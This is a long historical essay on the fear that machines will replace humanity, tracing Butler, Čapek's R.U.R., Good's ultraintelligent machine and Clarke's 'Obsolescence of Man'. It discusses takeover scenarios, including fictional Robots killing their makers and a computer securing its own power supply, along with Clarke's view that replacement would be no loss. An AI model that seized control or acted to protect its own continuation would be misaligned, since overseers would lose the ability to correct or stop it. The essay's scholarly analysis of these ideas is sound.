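# The fear that machines will replace humanity, from Čapek's R.U.R. to Clarke, and why most observers of the time dismissed it

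## What it means for machines to replace humanity

Machines would replace humanity if the human species died out, or lost its leading place in the world, and machines took over what humans did. Victorian writers were the first to set out this idea. In the half-century after the First World War, it spread from plays and magazine stories to essays by scientists. A few of these scientists defended it as a forecast, but most people who commented on it dismissed it. The period covered here runs from 1920, when the Czech writer Karel Čapek published his play *R.U.R.*, to 1972 and 1973, when specialists gave their opinions in polls and at meetings. *R.U.R.* is the plainest example of replacement, since its artificial workers kill their makers and take over the earth.

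Displacement is a smaller matter, in which machines take particular jobs but people remain in charge of their world. In *The Mind of the Machine*, a 1968 essay for Playboy, the science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke gave the example of a semiskilled worker who loses his place to a couple of milligrams of microelectronics. Clarke thought that automation had so far created more work than it had destroyed, though he expected that to change. He kept worries about employment separate from his larger prediction that humans would cease to be the dominant species.

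Takeover means that machines gain the power to decide human affairs without human consent. Clarke's essay retells a very short story by Fredric Brown in which people ask a supercomputer whether there is a God. The computer makes sure that no human controls its power supply, then replies that there is one now. The computer is in charge, but the human species still exists. Replacement can happen without a takeover. In John W. Campbell's "The Last Evolution" (1932), people and machines live together peacefully until invaders arrive from another solar system. The machines design ever better successors to fight the invaders off, and the last of these is the only species left on Earth. *Past Visions of Artificial Futures* (Taylor and Dorin, 2018) traces this and other magazine stories back to Victorian sources.

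Merging means that people join machines to their own bodies until it is hard to say where one stops and the other starts. In 1929 J. D. Bernal, a British crystallographer, imagined people replacing one organ after another with an artificial one until perhaps only the brain remained, and he saw this as the proper continuation of human evolution. Clarke discussed the idea in "The Obsolescence of Man", a chapter of his book *Profiles of the Future* (1962; Arsov's *Quotes*, 2025, transcribes long passages from the 1999 edition). He treated merging as a separate possibility that many people found more horrifying than replacement. He doubted that it would last, because the living part might become a hindrance to the rest, and on that view merging is a stage on the way to replacement.

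### Samuel Butler and the evolution of machines

The argument that machines could replace humanity is older than the computer. Samuel Butler (1835–1902), an English writer, moved to New Zealand in 1859 and read Darwin's *Origin of Species* soon after arriving. On 13 June 1863, The Press, a Christchurch newspaper, published his letter *Darwin Among the Machines*, signed "Cellarius".

Butler began by observing that machines had developed much faster than animals and plants, from the simple lever to the engines of the *Great Eastern*, the giant steamship of the day. He proposed treating machines as a new kingdom of life, with its own lines of descent, useless leftover organs and extinctions (he thought the pocket watch might one day make the clock extinct). He argued that usefulness to people shaped the development of machines as natural selection shaped that of animals. People were also giving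 machines the power to regulate themselves, which he thought would be to them what intellect had been to the human race. He concluded that "we are ourselves creating our own successors".

Butler did not expect the machines that succeeded humanity to kill anyone. They would have good reason to look after the people who fed, repaired and built them. Man would become to the machine what the horse and the dog are to man, and would probably live better than in his wild state. But Butler also thought people were coming to depend on machines, and that more of them spent their lives tending machines every day. He ended the letter by calling for every machine to be destroyed at once, and added that anyone who thought this impossible was admitting that people could no longer do without the machines that ruled them.

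Butler's argument from dependence is stronger than his argument from speed. The argument from speed extrapolates from the steam engine, which had improved very fast by 1863, but nothing in that record showed that machines would ever think. The argument from dependence does not require thinking machines, only that people arrange their lives around machinery until they cannot give it up, and Butler could point to that happening around him. Its weakness, as he admitted, is that people keep some control over machines as long as machines cannot reproduce without human help.

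Butler went on reworking the idea for years. His second letter to the newspaper, in 1865, took nearly the opposite line and described machines as extensions of the human body, an early version of the idea of merging with machines. According to his preface to *Erewhon*, he also enlarged the first letter for a London paper in 1865, and then again for the novel, which came out in 1872. There it became "The Book of the Machines", three chapters that he presented as the treatise of a philosopher in an imaginary country.

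The treatise supports the argument from speed with rough figures. If conscious beings have existed for twenty million years, machines have come a long way in just the last thousand, and the world may last another twenty million. It also answers the difficulty about reproduction. According to Taylor and Dorin, Butler now likened a complicated machine to a city or a society, and pointed out that plants need bees to pollinate them and that only some members of an ant colony breed. If reproduction in nature can be collective, then machines that make other machines in a factory are reproducing too. People improve machines because it is profitable, so machines benefit from what he called "man's grovelling preference for his material over his spiritual interests". Meanwhile, he argued, easy living removes the pressure that kept human bodies strong, and the race degenerates.

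It is hard to say how far Butler believed any of this. Some reviewers read the chapters as a satire on Darwin. Butler denied it in the preface to the second edition, where he professed the deepest admiration for Darwin, but he went on to describe the machine chapters as an example of "the specious misuse of analogy", aimed at another book that he declined to name. Later writers who cite him as a prophet, including Clarke, are borrowing an argument that its own inventor called specious. His remark does not refute the argument, but it does mean that the analogy with evolution needs support from somewhere else.

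### From Čapek to Clarke

Čapek and Clarke, who stand at opposite ends of the period, imagined very different machines. Karel Čapek (1890–1938) was a Czech playwright, novelist and journalist. *R.U.R.*, first performed in Prague on 25 January 1921, introduced the word "robot". The SF Encyclopedia's entry *Čapek, Karel* says that his brother Josef suggested the word, from the Czech for a serf's compulsory labour. Čapek's Robots contain no metal. In a 1935 newspaper column, published in English as *The Author of the Robots Defends Himself* (1996), he explained that he had imagined a new, chemically synthesised substance that behaves much like living matter. Arthur C. Clarke (1917–2008) was an Englishman who worked on radar in the Royal Air Force and then, as the IEEE Computer Society's *Arthur C. Clarke* records, took a first-class degree in physics and mathematics. In 1945 he proposed using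 satellites to relay broadcasts round the world. Physics World's obituary, *Arthur C Clarke dies at 90* (2008), credits him with nearly a hundred books. His machine was the electronic computer and whatever might descend from it, made of metal and plastic. Doubts about whether circuits can think therefore count against Clarke's idea but not Čapek's, and Čapek shared them.

Several others took up the idea between Čapek and Clarke. Bernal's book and S. Fowler Wright's story "Automata", in which machines learn to service themselves and design their own offspring, both appeared in 1929. American magazines printed many such stories in the 1930s. When the first large electronic computers appeared in the late 1940s, people soon nicknamed them "giant brains", which annoyed most scientists. In 1951, by Clarke's account, the mathematician John von Neumann established that a machine can in principle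 build any machine, including itself. This resolved, at least in theory, the difficulty Butler had faced in 1863. Clarke began the essays that became *Profiles of the Future* in 1961.

Much of the later dispute is about what kind of thing a computer is. A stored-program computer keeps its instructions in the same memory as the numbers it works on. An operator can give it a new task by loading a new program, without rewiring it, so the same machine can calculate a payroll and play chess. A learning program changes some of its own stored numbers based on its results. Suppose a draughts program judges a position by counting several features, such as pieces and kings, and multiplying each count by a weight. After every game, it raises the weights associated with winning and lowers the others. After a thousand games, its play depends on weights that no person chose. The programmer wrote the rule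 for changing them but may not know their current values.

The principle does not depend on electronics. Around 1867 Alfred Marshall, later a famous economist, read a paper to a Cambridge debating club about an imaginary machine with wheels for a brain. Bands connected the wheels, and whenever two wheels moved at the same time, the band between them tightened. Taylor and Dorin see this as a form of learning by association. Marshall thought the machine might also make others like itself, with small variations, and that natural selection would then act on them. Hardly anyone knew of the paper, which was not published until 1994.

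In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the British mathematician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good's machines would design their own successors, whereas Butler's had evolved through the market. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control", a condition Vernor Vinge quotes in *Technological Singularity*. Good also thought it more probable than not that someone would build one before the year 2000, but nobody did.

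### The argument in four steps

These writers differ a good deal in tone and in detail, but the case that they make between them has a common skeleton.

1. Machines come to match people.
2. People use them everywhere.
3. People lose control of the machines, or are no longer needed.
4. Humanity disappears, or survives on sufferance.

Good's reasoning applies to step one, and it suggests that machines would soon surpass people after matching them. Clarke's essay in Playboy quotes Marvin Minsky, a leading researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, as saying that it is unreasonable to suppose machines could become nearly as intelligent as people and then stop.

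Step two depends on ordinary commercial motives. According to The MIT Press Reader's *The Czech Play That Gave Us the Word 'Robot'*, Čapek's factory sells Robots because each can do the work of two and a half men. Every buyer therefore has a sound reason to buy and doesn't need to want the eventual result.

Step three uses "or" because people might lose either control or usefulness while keeping the other for some time. Good's condition about docility concerns control. So does a remark Clarke found ominous, in which Minsky wondered whether people could keep some control over superior machines, "assuming that we would want to". Clarke's forecast about work concerns usefulness. He expected that well before the late twenty-first century, even a superior man's talents would be as hard to sell as his muscles.

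Step four covers a wide range of endings, from the massacre in *R.U.R.* to the comfortable captivity in Butler's letter. In 1968 Clarke asked what the best human population would be in a world run by machines. He thought it would almost certainly be very low and might be zero, though he went on to imagine the survivors living quite happily.

Refuting any one step defeats the argument in this form, and most of the historical objections are to a single step.

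People who said that no machine can match the human mind rejected step one. If they were right, Good's machine and Clarke's successors are impossible. Their objection doesn't affect Butler's argument from dependence, which doesn't require a machine with a mind.

Step three drew the greatest variety of objections. The best known goes back to Ada Lovelace, the nineteenth-century mathematician who wrote about Charles Babbage's plans for a mechanical computer. Lovelace's objection is that a machine originates nothing and does only what people order it to do. A machine like that could be very powerful and very common, and control would still rest with whoever gave the orders. (Critics also used the point against step one, to argue that no machine could be original, and Clarke met it mostly in that form.)

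Other critics replied that machines have no wish to rule. Clarke agreed and thought the hostile machine of the comic strips absurd, but he still expected machines to replace humanity, because they could make people redundant without rebelling. The claim that people will still be needed and in charge is meant to address this possibility. Butler had already made a version of that claim when he observed that machines cannot feed, repair or reproduce themselves without human help, and he had also named the condition under which it would fail.

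None of these critics was attacking step two. They took it for granted that people would go on buying useful machines.

Someone could accept all four steps and still complain that it was too early to plan for such things, since that complaint concerns only the date and therefore how much immediate effort the problem deserves. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, makes the same distinction in *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021), which catalogues present-day objections. He classifies "too far" as an objection about priorities, separate from technical objections such as the claims that superintelligence is impossible or that people can always switch a machine off. He is a partisan who calls some of his opponents deniers, but one can use his classification without sharing his opinion of them.

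Clarke accepted that machines would replace humanity but thought this would be no loss. Yampolskiy lists a modern version of this view, "let the smarter beings win", among the ethical objections. Evidence about what computers can do doesn't bear on whether replacement would be a loss. Anyone who wants to answer Clarke has to say what would be lost if something cleverer replaced human beings.

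## How humanity ends in Čapek's R.U.R., and why he denied that it was a forecast

*R.U.R.* goes through all four steps of the argument for replacement. People first lose their usefulness, then their control, and by the epilogue only one human is alive. Čapek did not write the play as a forecast, and he later refused any responsibility for the idea that machines could take the place of people. But he gave the story prices, output figures, shareholders and wars, so a reader can check each step.

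English-speaking audiences of the 1920s saw a shortened play. Čapek's *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)* (1923), which Paul Selver translated and Nigel Playfair adapted, lacks most of the final speech, one of the leading Robots, and an outburst about why women have stopped having children. The Robot and the outburst are in the Czech text, which Project Gutenberg put online as Čapek's *R.U.R* (2004). Some of the cuts removed a character's reasons and kept only the event. Blackbird (2022), an American literary journal, reports a general consensus that the English editions adapted the play rather freely and even bowdlerised it.

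### From old Rossum's laboratory to cheap labour

The story begins in 1920, when old Rossum, a physiologist, goes to a remote island to study sea creatures. In 1932 he discovers the synthetic living matter from which Robots are later made. He wants to use it to build a complete human being and so prove that God was never necessary; he has no interest in labour. He spends several years on an artificial dog, which dies within days, and ten years on an artificial man, which lives for three days. The work is slow because he insists on copying everything, down to the appendix and the tonsils.

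His nephew, an engineer, thinks it absurd to spend ten years making a man when nature does it faster. Young Rossum goes through human anatomy looking for things to leave out. Harry Domin, the factory's general manager, tells a visitor, Helena Glory, that a man feels happy, plays the piano and likes going for a walk, but none of this helps him to weave or count. Domin says the best worker is the cheapest, which means the one with the fewest needs. In David Wyllie's unabridged translation of Čapek's *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)* (2010), Domin says the age of production followed the age of research when the nephew arrived.

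The Robots have excellent memories and no tastes, wishes or fear of death. In the Czech text, Domin says that they could easily teach at a university but never think of anything new. This is Lovelace's objection, and the managers rely on it for their safety. They let missionaries and anarchists preach to the Robots, because the Robots remember every word but don't act on it.

Čapek describes the Robot factory as a cross between a bakery, a textile mill and a car plant. Troughs mix the paste for a thousand Robots at a time, mills spin nerves and veins by the mile, and workers on an assembly line each add one part. In the Czech text, the factory makes fifteen thousand Robots a day.

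Busman, the commercial manager, says that a Robot cost ten thousand dollars fifteen years earlier and now costs a hundred and fifty, including clothes (a hundred and twenty in the Czech text). Running it costs three-quarters of a cent an hour, including food. The better Robots last about twenty years. If one works twelve hours a day for that long, its purchase price adds less than a fifth of a cent to each hour. Since each Robot replaces two and a half men, the owner gets one man's work for less than half a cent an hour, a wage nobody could live on.

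Employers cannot refuse to buy Robots either, because Busman says that factories must order them at once to lower their costs or go under. The company has put half a million Robots on the Argentine pampas to grow corn. Bread has come down to two cents a pound, and Busman expects everything to cost a tenth of its current price in five years.

Alquist, the company's builder, points out that every worker in the world will then be unemployed. Domin agrees and welcomes this. He says that within ten years goods will have practically no price, poverty will be over, and people will live only to perfect themselves. In the Czech text he admits that terrible things may happen first and that nobody can prevent them. Alquist answers that there was some virtue in toil and weariness. Domin replies that people who are remaking the world cannot take account of what gets lost.

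### War and the end of births

The second act takes place ten years later. Helena has married Domin, and she reminds him of what has gone wrong since. Workmen in America rose against the Robots and smashed them, and people gave the Robots firearms to use against the workmen. Governments then turned Robots into soldiers, and there were many wars. Domin says that these troubles are passing and that the company foresaw them.

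This sequence is the best-constructed part of the plot. Workers who lose their jobs usually still have some power, because employers need labour and governments need soldiers. In the play, Robots take that power away by replacing people in both roles. By the time anyone wants to reverse the change, they would have to fight Robot infantry that needs no pay and feels no sympathy.

Helena's old nurse, Nana, slowly reads a week-old newspaper. It reports that Robot soldiers in a Balkan war have killed more than seven hundred thousand civilians in occupied territory. Helena notices that they were evidently following their commander's orders. In Madrid, Robot infantry has fired on a crowd, killing or wounding nine thousand people. In both reports the Robots are obeying human beings, not rebelling, so neither would surprise someone who believes that a machine can only follow orders.

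According to the same newspaper, no births were reported anywhere in the world in the past week, once again. Nana takes this as God's punishment. Dr Gall, the head of the physiological department, tells Helena that nobody knows the cause. He says that so many Robots have made people superfluous, and that one might almost think nature had taken offence.

Alquist gives a fuller explanation in the Czech text. He says people have stopped having children because nobody needs human work or human pain any more. The whole world has become one mad orgy, in which people no longer even reach out for their food, and women will not bear children to superfluous men. The 1923 English version omits this speech, so its audiences had only Nana's verdict and Gall's guess.

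Neither version explains how births would stop. Idleness and despair might make them rarer, but it is hard to see why they would end births in every country at once. *Prove You're Not a Robot*, a recent essay in the Los Angeles Review of Books, describes births as stopping for unknown reasons, "but somehow appropriately". That seems right, because the event fits the play's theme but does not follow from anything else in the play, whereas the factories' orders and the governments' armies do.

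In the 1923 version, Gall also explains why nobody halts production. Universities send long petitions warning that mankind will die out, but the shareholders refuse to consider them. Governments want more Robots for their armies, and manufacturers are ordering them "like mad". No one dares to demand a complete stop, because the public finds it more convenient to have Robots do the work and would stone anyone who made such a demand.

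Each party in Gall's account has a sensible reason to keep using Robots. A manufacturer who stopped buying them would go bankrupt without bringing back a single birth. A government that gave up its Robot regiments would lose its next war. All of them would be better off if everyone stopped together, but there is nobody to arrange it. In the Czech original, Gall makes the remark about stoning but says little of the rest. He complains about Domin instead, saying that men with ideas should have no influence on the affairs of the world.

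### Gall's altered Robots and the revolt

Helena first came to the island as the envoy of a league that wanted to free the Robots, and she never quite gives up that aim. She asks Gall to give them souls. He believes he can't, but that he can change the physical side of whatever a soul is, and over three years he makes a few hundred Robots more irritable and more sensitive. He had already been working on pain nerves, because Robots who felt no pain kept putting their hands into machinery. Helena hoped that Robots who were more like people would understand people and stop hating them, but Domin tells her that "nobody can hate man more than man."

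Radius is one of the altered Robots, and Gall has given him an exceptionally good brain. Helena puts him in charge of the library so that he can read everything. He smashes the statues and refuses to work because, he says, people only talk and give orders. When she offers to have him put in charge of other Robots, he answers that he wants to be master over people. Domin, who runs the factory, has the same ambition. He uses the same Czech word for master, *pán*, when he promises that man will be master of creation, and again during the siege when he explains what he had hoped for.

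The company's rule is to send any Robot who behaves like this to the stamping mill, which grinds up defective stock, but Helena has Radius spared. She saves him again when he is leading the siege and Fabry, the chief engineer, is aiming a revolver at him.

News of the revolt comes from Le Havre, where Robots have founded their first organisation. They seize firearms, telegraphs, radio stations, railways and ships. The managers hear nothing for a week, and when the mail boat arrives exactly on time, they drink to the timetable and conclude that the danger is over. The boat carries only bales of leaflets with orders for the Robots of the world to kill every man and woman, save the factories, railways, machinery, mines and raw materials, and then go back to work.

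Minutes earlier, Domin had been describing his plan to prevent further trouble. He meant to open a factory in every country and build Robots of different colours and languages, who would never understand one another. People would then encourage them to quarrel, and the Robots' hatred of each other would keep humanity safe for a hundred years.

Numbers alone probably do not explain how the Robots could win. Hallemeier, who trains them, says that they outnumber people by a thousand to one, but that can only be true of the island, where some thirty people live among a hundred thousand Robots. Two other remarks allow rough estimates for the world. Busman works out that Gall's few hundred altered Robots are one in every million, which implies a total of a few hundred million. In the epilogue, eight million Robots have died in a year and the rest expect to be gone within twenty, which suggests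 a total of about 160 million. The earth held nearly two billion people when Čapek wrote the play, so people still outnumbered Robots several times over unless the wars had already killed most of them. The Robots' advantage lay in the weapons and communications they had seized, and in military training that human governments had paid for.

The managers think they still have something to bargain with, because Robots cannot reproduce and only old Rossum's manuscript explains how to make them. Busman proposes trading it for safe passage by sea, and the others vote in favor. Domin goes to fetch it but finds only ashes, because Helena burned both copies that morning. She wanted to close the factory and thought that children might then be born again.

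Busman runs out to offer the Robots half a billion in banknotes and cheques, but he touches the electrified railing and dies. The Robots take the power station and kill everyone except Alquist, whom Radius spares because he works with his hands.

Burning the manuscript harms the Robots more than it harms humanity. The order to kill had already gone out, and selling the manuscript would have saved about thirty people but let the Robots multiply. A year later the Robots have dug a billion tons of coal, run nine million spindles day and night, and have no room left for what they make. When Alquist asks whom it is all for, they say they had thought it was for future generations, but their machines for making new Robots produce only shapeless lumps. They have searched the world for another human being who might help and found nobody. When Alquist asks why they destroyed mankind, Radius tells him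 to read history, since "slaughter and domination are necessary if you would be human beings."

Then Alquist finds two of Gall's Robots, Primus and a young woman Gall had named after Helena. He threatens to dissect one of them, and each offers to die in the other's place. He sends them away together as a new Adam and Eve, so although humanity is gone, something very like it may be starting again. In June 1923 Čapek sent the play's closing lines, which he said the English version had suppressed, to Edward Marsh, an English civil servant and patron of the arts. In them Alquist rejoices that life will not perish. Audiences who never heard those lines had more reason to think the play hopeless.

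### Three routes to extinction

The play combines three ways humanity could end, which differ in speed and in what they require. First, people might no longer be needed, which by itself leads to Domin's paradise or Alquist's orgy, with everyone still alive in both. Second, people might stop being born, which would empty the earth within about a lifetime even if no Robot were hostile. Third, the Robots might kill people, which takes at most a year or so in the play.

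Once births have stopped, humanity will die out anyway, and the revolt only makes it happen sooner. Most later discussion of robots has focused on the killing, and the best-known remedy, Isaac Asimov's rule that a robot may not harm a human being, does not prevent the other two routes to humanity's end.

While the Robots stand silently outside the railings, the managers argue about whose fault the rebellion is. Gall confesses that he changed some of the Robots. Busman replies that one altered Robot in a million cannot matter. His arithmetic is sound, but his conclusion does not follow, because ordinary Robots obey and a rebellion needs only a few who are willing to give a different order. In the Czech text, Gall mentions that the company sold Damon, the best of his altered Robots, to Le Havre, where the first Robot organisation later appears. English audiences lost this link between the altered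 Robots and the rebellion.

Without Gall's experiment there would probably have been no revolt. Even before it, a Robot would occasionally throw everything down and gnash its teeth. Helena took this for a sign of a soul and the managers took it for a manufacturing flaw, but these fits never led to a revolt. Gall can be blamed for the massacre but not for the extinction, because human births had stopped for other reasons.

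Busman blames the number of Robots, and says that demand, rather than the managers, determined it. This explains why the Robots were everywhere and why every petition failed, but not why they would want to kill anyone. The theory is also convenient for a sales manager, because it spreads the guilt over every customer.

Alquist blames profit and progress, and the shareholders' dividends in particular. In the Czech text he accuses science and technology by name, then Domin, himself and everyone else. Domin replies that he never did an hour's work for the dividends. He wanted to abolish degrading labour and turn all of mankind into an aristocracy, and nothing in the play suggests that he is lying. He and the investors wanted the same output for different reasons, so purer motives probably would not have saved anybody.

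The charge against governments is harder to answer. Gall calls it a crime that old Europe taught the Robots to fight. Without the Robot armies, the same few hundred agitators would have been leading street-sweepers and farmhands with no experience of weapons. The massacre requires very many Robots, military training, and a handful of Robots with wills of their own. Busman supplied the first, the governments the second, and Gall the third. Only the failure of births has no identifiable author, and the characters attribute it to God and nature.

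### What the first audiences made of it

Few of the play's first commentators seem to have asked whether any of this could happen. *R.U.R.* opened in New York in October 1922 and ran for 184 performances. Broun (1922), in *In the New York Theaters*, called it an intellectual melodrama about the problems of modern society, especially "the relation of man and machinery". The London production opened the following April. Stránský (1923), in *R.U.R. v Londýně*, a note in the Czech newspaper Lidové noviny, reported its success and quoted London reviewers who compared Čapek with H. G. Wells.

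On the afternoon of 21 June 1923, the essayist and novelist G. K. Chesterton, the Member of Parliament Commander Kenworthy and Bernard Shaw debated the play's meaning at a full St Martin's Theatre in London. The Spectator (1923) reported that Chesterton assumed the play was a symbolic treatment of industry and capitalism. He called the rise of capitalism "headlong yet casual", and described Bright and Cobden, the Victorian champions of free trade, as reckless romantics who had committed their country to something they did not understand. He said the directors of an over-mechanised society might one day have a super-Robot that produced exactly what they liked while everybody else starved, and that the people would then rise up and remove it.

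Kenworthy took the play as a lesson about the madness of war and the need for internationalism. He pointed to the scientists' attempt to break up the unity of the Robots, presumably meaning Domin's scheme for national factories. The text supports his reading well, since the armies do more than anything else to make the revolt possible.

In this report, both men treated the Robots as standing for something already present in 1923, and discussed that. They set the scenario aside without arguing that artificial workers were impossible or would never rebel.

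Čapek replied the next month in the Saturday Review with "The Meaning of R.U.R." He thought his critics had paid too much attention to one of his devices, the Robots. Seton Hill University's *RUR* quotes him as saying that "as the author I was much more interested in men than in Robots". He called the play a comedy, partly about science and partly about truth. The comedy of science is that a product of the human brain escapes human control. The comedy of truth is that everyone in the play is right. Domin is right that technology frees people from drudgery, Alquist is right that it demoralises them, and even the Robots have a case.

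This explains why the argument about blame is never settled, but it is weak as a denial that the events could happen. Čapek was telling his readers what interested him, and an author may take little interest in a real danger. The loss of control that he found comic is also the third step of the argument for replacement.

Čapek went much further twelve years later, in a column defending his Robots. According to Ars Technica's *A “robot” should be chemical, not steel, argues man who coined the word* (2024), the column appeared in Lidové noviny on 9 June 1935, and Čapek was unhappy that "robot" had come to mean a mechanical being. In the column he rejected with horror the thought that machines could ever replace people, or that life, love or rebellion could awaken in cogwheels. He thought that believing this overrated machinery and insulted life.

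Čapek offered this as a conviction about life, without evidence about machines. Even if he was right, it applies to only part of his plot. A revolt may well need something like a will, which the Robots in the play get from Gall's changes to their physiology. But they don't need a will to do the work of two and a half men for less than a cent an hour, or to fire on a crowd in Madrid on an officer's order. Machines that never loved or rebelled could still make people unnecessary and kill them on someone's instructions.

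A year after the column, Čapek published *War with the Newts*, a novel in which people breed intelligent newts as cheap labour and rival states arm them, until the newts begin to sink the continents. He dropped the synthetic workers of *R.U.R.* but kept the commerce and the arms race, so he seems to have taken those parts seriously, whatever he thought of metal robots.

### Whether an allegory can say anything about the future

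Critics have read *R.U.R.* as an allegory of mass production, of class revolt and of human pride, and each reading explains much of the play. A review in *Issues in Science and Technology* gives one version of the mass-production reading, in which people in danger of becoming robotic drudges create robots to reclaim their humanity.

If one of these readings is correct, Čapek was not trying to predict how artificial workers would behave, but that tells us nothing about how they would in fact behave. People do not worry that pigs will take over farms because they know what pigs are like, not because George Orwell's *Animal Farm* is an allegory of the Russian Revolution. To find out whether machines could replace humanity, one has to look at machines and the people who buy them.

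The same reasoning counts against anyone who cites the play as a warning. The Robots revolt because Čapek wrote the plot that way. A vivid story can make an event seem more likely without adding any evidence for it, and the play's worldwide success isn't evidence either.

A story can set out a mechanism that readers may then compare with the world. Stepney, a computer scientist at the University of York, reads R.U.R. this way. Stepney (2019) declines to discuss whether the Robots are metaphors, interprets them as "actual physical robots", and takes Čapek's clues about his world literally. Only a literal reader has any reason to work out how many Robots there are, or to be bothered that births stop without a cause. A reader can reasonably accept the sterility as a symbol of a useless life, but is then no longer treating it as something that might happen.

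The allegory of mass production makes the scenario a little more plausible. It succeeds as satire because audiences recognised the manufacturer who must buy the product or fail and the shareholder who refuses any limits. Such people behave the same way whether the product is a Robot, a motor car or a machine gun. If Čapek drew them accurately, the play gives some support to the second step of the argument, that people would use such workers everywhere, and to part of the third. It doesn't support the first step, that someone can make a Robot, because the behaviour of shareholders is not evidence of that.

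The view that humanity is punished for its pride draws on old Rossum's wish to do without God, Nana's talk of punishment, and Domin's plan to divide the Robots by language, which recalls the Tower of Babel. On this view humanity deserves its end, and the (human) sterility in the play makes more sense than it does under any economic explanation. But punishment needs someone to inflict it, so a reader who doesn't share Nana's faith can learn from this view what Čapek's characters did wrong, but not what would happen to a real company that did the same.

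*R.U.R.* has elements of a class revolt. The Robots are named after the labour of serfs, and their manifesto echoes the *Communist Manifesto* and calls man a parasite. But the Robots cannot simply stand for the workers, because the play also has human workers, who lose their jobs, smash the Robots and face Robot guns. If the Robots did stand for the workers, only a ruling class would die in the third act, and humanity would survive.

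The same passage is also a problem for Chesterton's version. He expected the people to rise up and remove the super-Robot, and took some comfort from that. In the play, people in America had already risen up years before the second act begins, and the rising ended with the Robots holding the firearms.

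## Clarke's argument that man will become obsolete and that this is no loss

In an essay, Clarke described an end of humanity similar to the one in Čapek's story. Čapek had refused to call his story a forecast, but Clarke said that he expected this ending and that nobody need be sorry about it.

According to Gary Westfahl's bibliography of Clarke, Playboy first printed "The Obsolescence of Man" in July 1961, under the title "Machina ex Deus". It became a chapter of *Profiles of the Future* a year later. Clarke kept revising the book, and the long passages now in circulation mostly come from the 1999 edition. He added later developments to that edition, such as the microchip and Deep Blue's victory over the chess champion Garry Kasparov. He also changed his examples of the first mechanical explorers from the Prospector and Ranger space probes to Voyagers and Pathfinders. The argument seems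 to have changed very little. Winner (1977) had already quoted its boldest lines, including the claim that people would have "nothing to regret", in *Autonomous Technology*, a study of the fear that technology has escaped human control.

### Tools, ape-men and computers

Clarke starts about a million years ago, with apes that picked up sticks and stones. Tool use favoured animals with the features of *Homo sapiens*, which walked upright, had clever hands and did not need large canine teeth, since a flint cut better. Clarke concluded that tools had invented man, and that the ape-men who first used them had doomed themselves by doing so.

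Later finds support part of this. Archaeologists have dug up stone tools in Kenya that are 3.3 million years old, older than any known human species, so Clarke was right that prehuman creatures used tools first. His claim about cause and effect is shakier. Chimpanzees in the Ivory Coast have cracked nuts with stones for over four thousand years and are still chimpanzees. Mumford (1970), in *The Myth of the Machine. The Pentagon of Power*, warned against treating tool-making as central to early man's survival. He thought that biologists and anthropologists had neglected a mass of other activities as a result. (Clarke had mocked Mumford's dislike of space travel elsewhere in *Profiles of the Future*.)

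Even if tools did make us human, that prehistory illustrates Clarke's forecast that machines will succeed us but gives little evidence for it. The ape-men's successors were their own descendants, each generation a little different from the last. Clarke acknowledged that this time the successor is the tool itself, and called this a twist in the plot. But the mechanism that produced humans is missing here, because natural selection acted on the creatures that held the flints, whereas engineers and customers decide which machines survive.

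Clarke's next premise is that technological evolution is far faster than biological evolution. This is plainly true, but it shows only that machines change quickly, in whatever direction people push them. Winner's main criticism, which applies here, was that writers like Clarke began with categories that left no room for free human agents, and then presented it as a discovery that the human role had shrunk to almost nothing.

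Clarke also held that computers had breached the barrier between brain and machine, which he ranked with the discovery that the earth goes round the sun. As evidence he cited programs that translated, composed music and played chess. Computers of the early 1960s did all three badly, so his argument depended on future progress, which later came in those three tasks. He answered the objection that a machine cannot surpass its designers by quoting the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who feared that machines would act too fast for people to check them.

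### Flesh and metal

Clarke had a low opinion of living tissue as a material. He wrote that an engineer asked to build a camera out of water and jelly, with no glass, metal or plastic, would call it impossible. Evolution produced such a camera, the eye, but it is a bad one. If you stare at the middle letter of a long word, the letters at either end blur. People cannot see infrared or ultraviolet, and as far as anyone knows no animal can detect radio waves. A body also has to grow several billionfold while it is being built, and then use most of its energy to rebuild itself.

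Some of these faults save resources. The eye sees only a small area sharply, but it can move, and Clarke himself noted that the brain could not process all the information from a better eye. The brain also uses little power, about twenty watts, while a single processor of the kind that trains current AI systems can draw several hundred. Clarke conceded that biology has one large advantage, since only living things seem able to develop from simple to complex without a designer. Intelligence may therefore have to begin in living things, even if it later moves to machines.

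Clarke expected living things to lose their other advantage, the ability to repair and copy themselves, since von Neumann had shown that machines could in principle do the same. Six decades later, no machine can make another from raw materials without people somewhere in the supply chain.

Clarke's favourite argument was about space. If the known universe were the size of the earth, he wrote, the part where people can live without protection would be about as big as an atom. Machines can withstand cold, vacuum and journeys lasting centuries. The evidence so far supports him, since every craft that has reached another planet has travelled without a crew. He also suggested that intelligence grows through struggle, so real genius would flourish only in space while "the dullards may remain on placid Earth". He compared the dullards to whales, which he thought had stopped making much use of their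 large brains after returning to an easy life in the sea.

Clarke's premise that machines do best where people cannot live supports replacement less than he supposed, because the two would have less to compete over and people could keep the one small place that suits them. He was also sure that intelligence passes from living things to machines and then spreads through space, so he needed to explain why we have seen no machines from other civilisations. *The Great Filter hypothesis* (2026) suggests that machines never become conscious and remain tools, since otherwise we would see them colonising the universe. That conclusion is too strong, because the nearest civilisation may be too far away to see, or there may be no others.

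### How big a mechanical brain would be

Clarke recalled that a famous neurophysiologist had said in the 1950s that an electronic model of the brain would be as large as the Empire State Building and need Niagara Falls to cool it. Clarke probably meant Warren McCulloch of the University of Illinois. According to Time, which did not mention a skyscraper, McCulloch told a meeting of electrical engineers that a calculator with ten million vacuum tubes would need the power of Niagara Falls to run and the Niagara River to cool it.

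Clarke answered that the brain fits ten billion neurons into a tenth of a cubic foot, or a hundred billion per cubic foot. He then gave the number of electronic components that engineers could pack into the same space.

| | Components per cubic foot | Brain's lead in density | Space for ten billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1950s | 100,000 | 1,000,000 times | 100,000 cubic feet |
| 1960s | 1,000,000 | 100,000 times | 10,000 cubic feet |
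| 1970s | 100,000,000 | 1,000 times | 100 cubic feet |
| Human brain | 100,000,000,000 | | 0.1 cubic feet |

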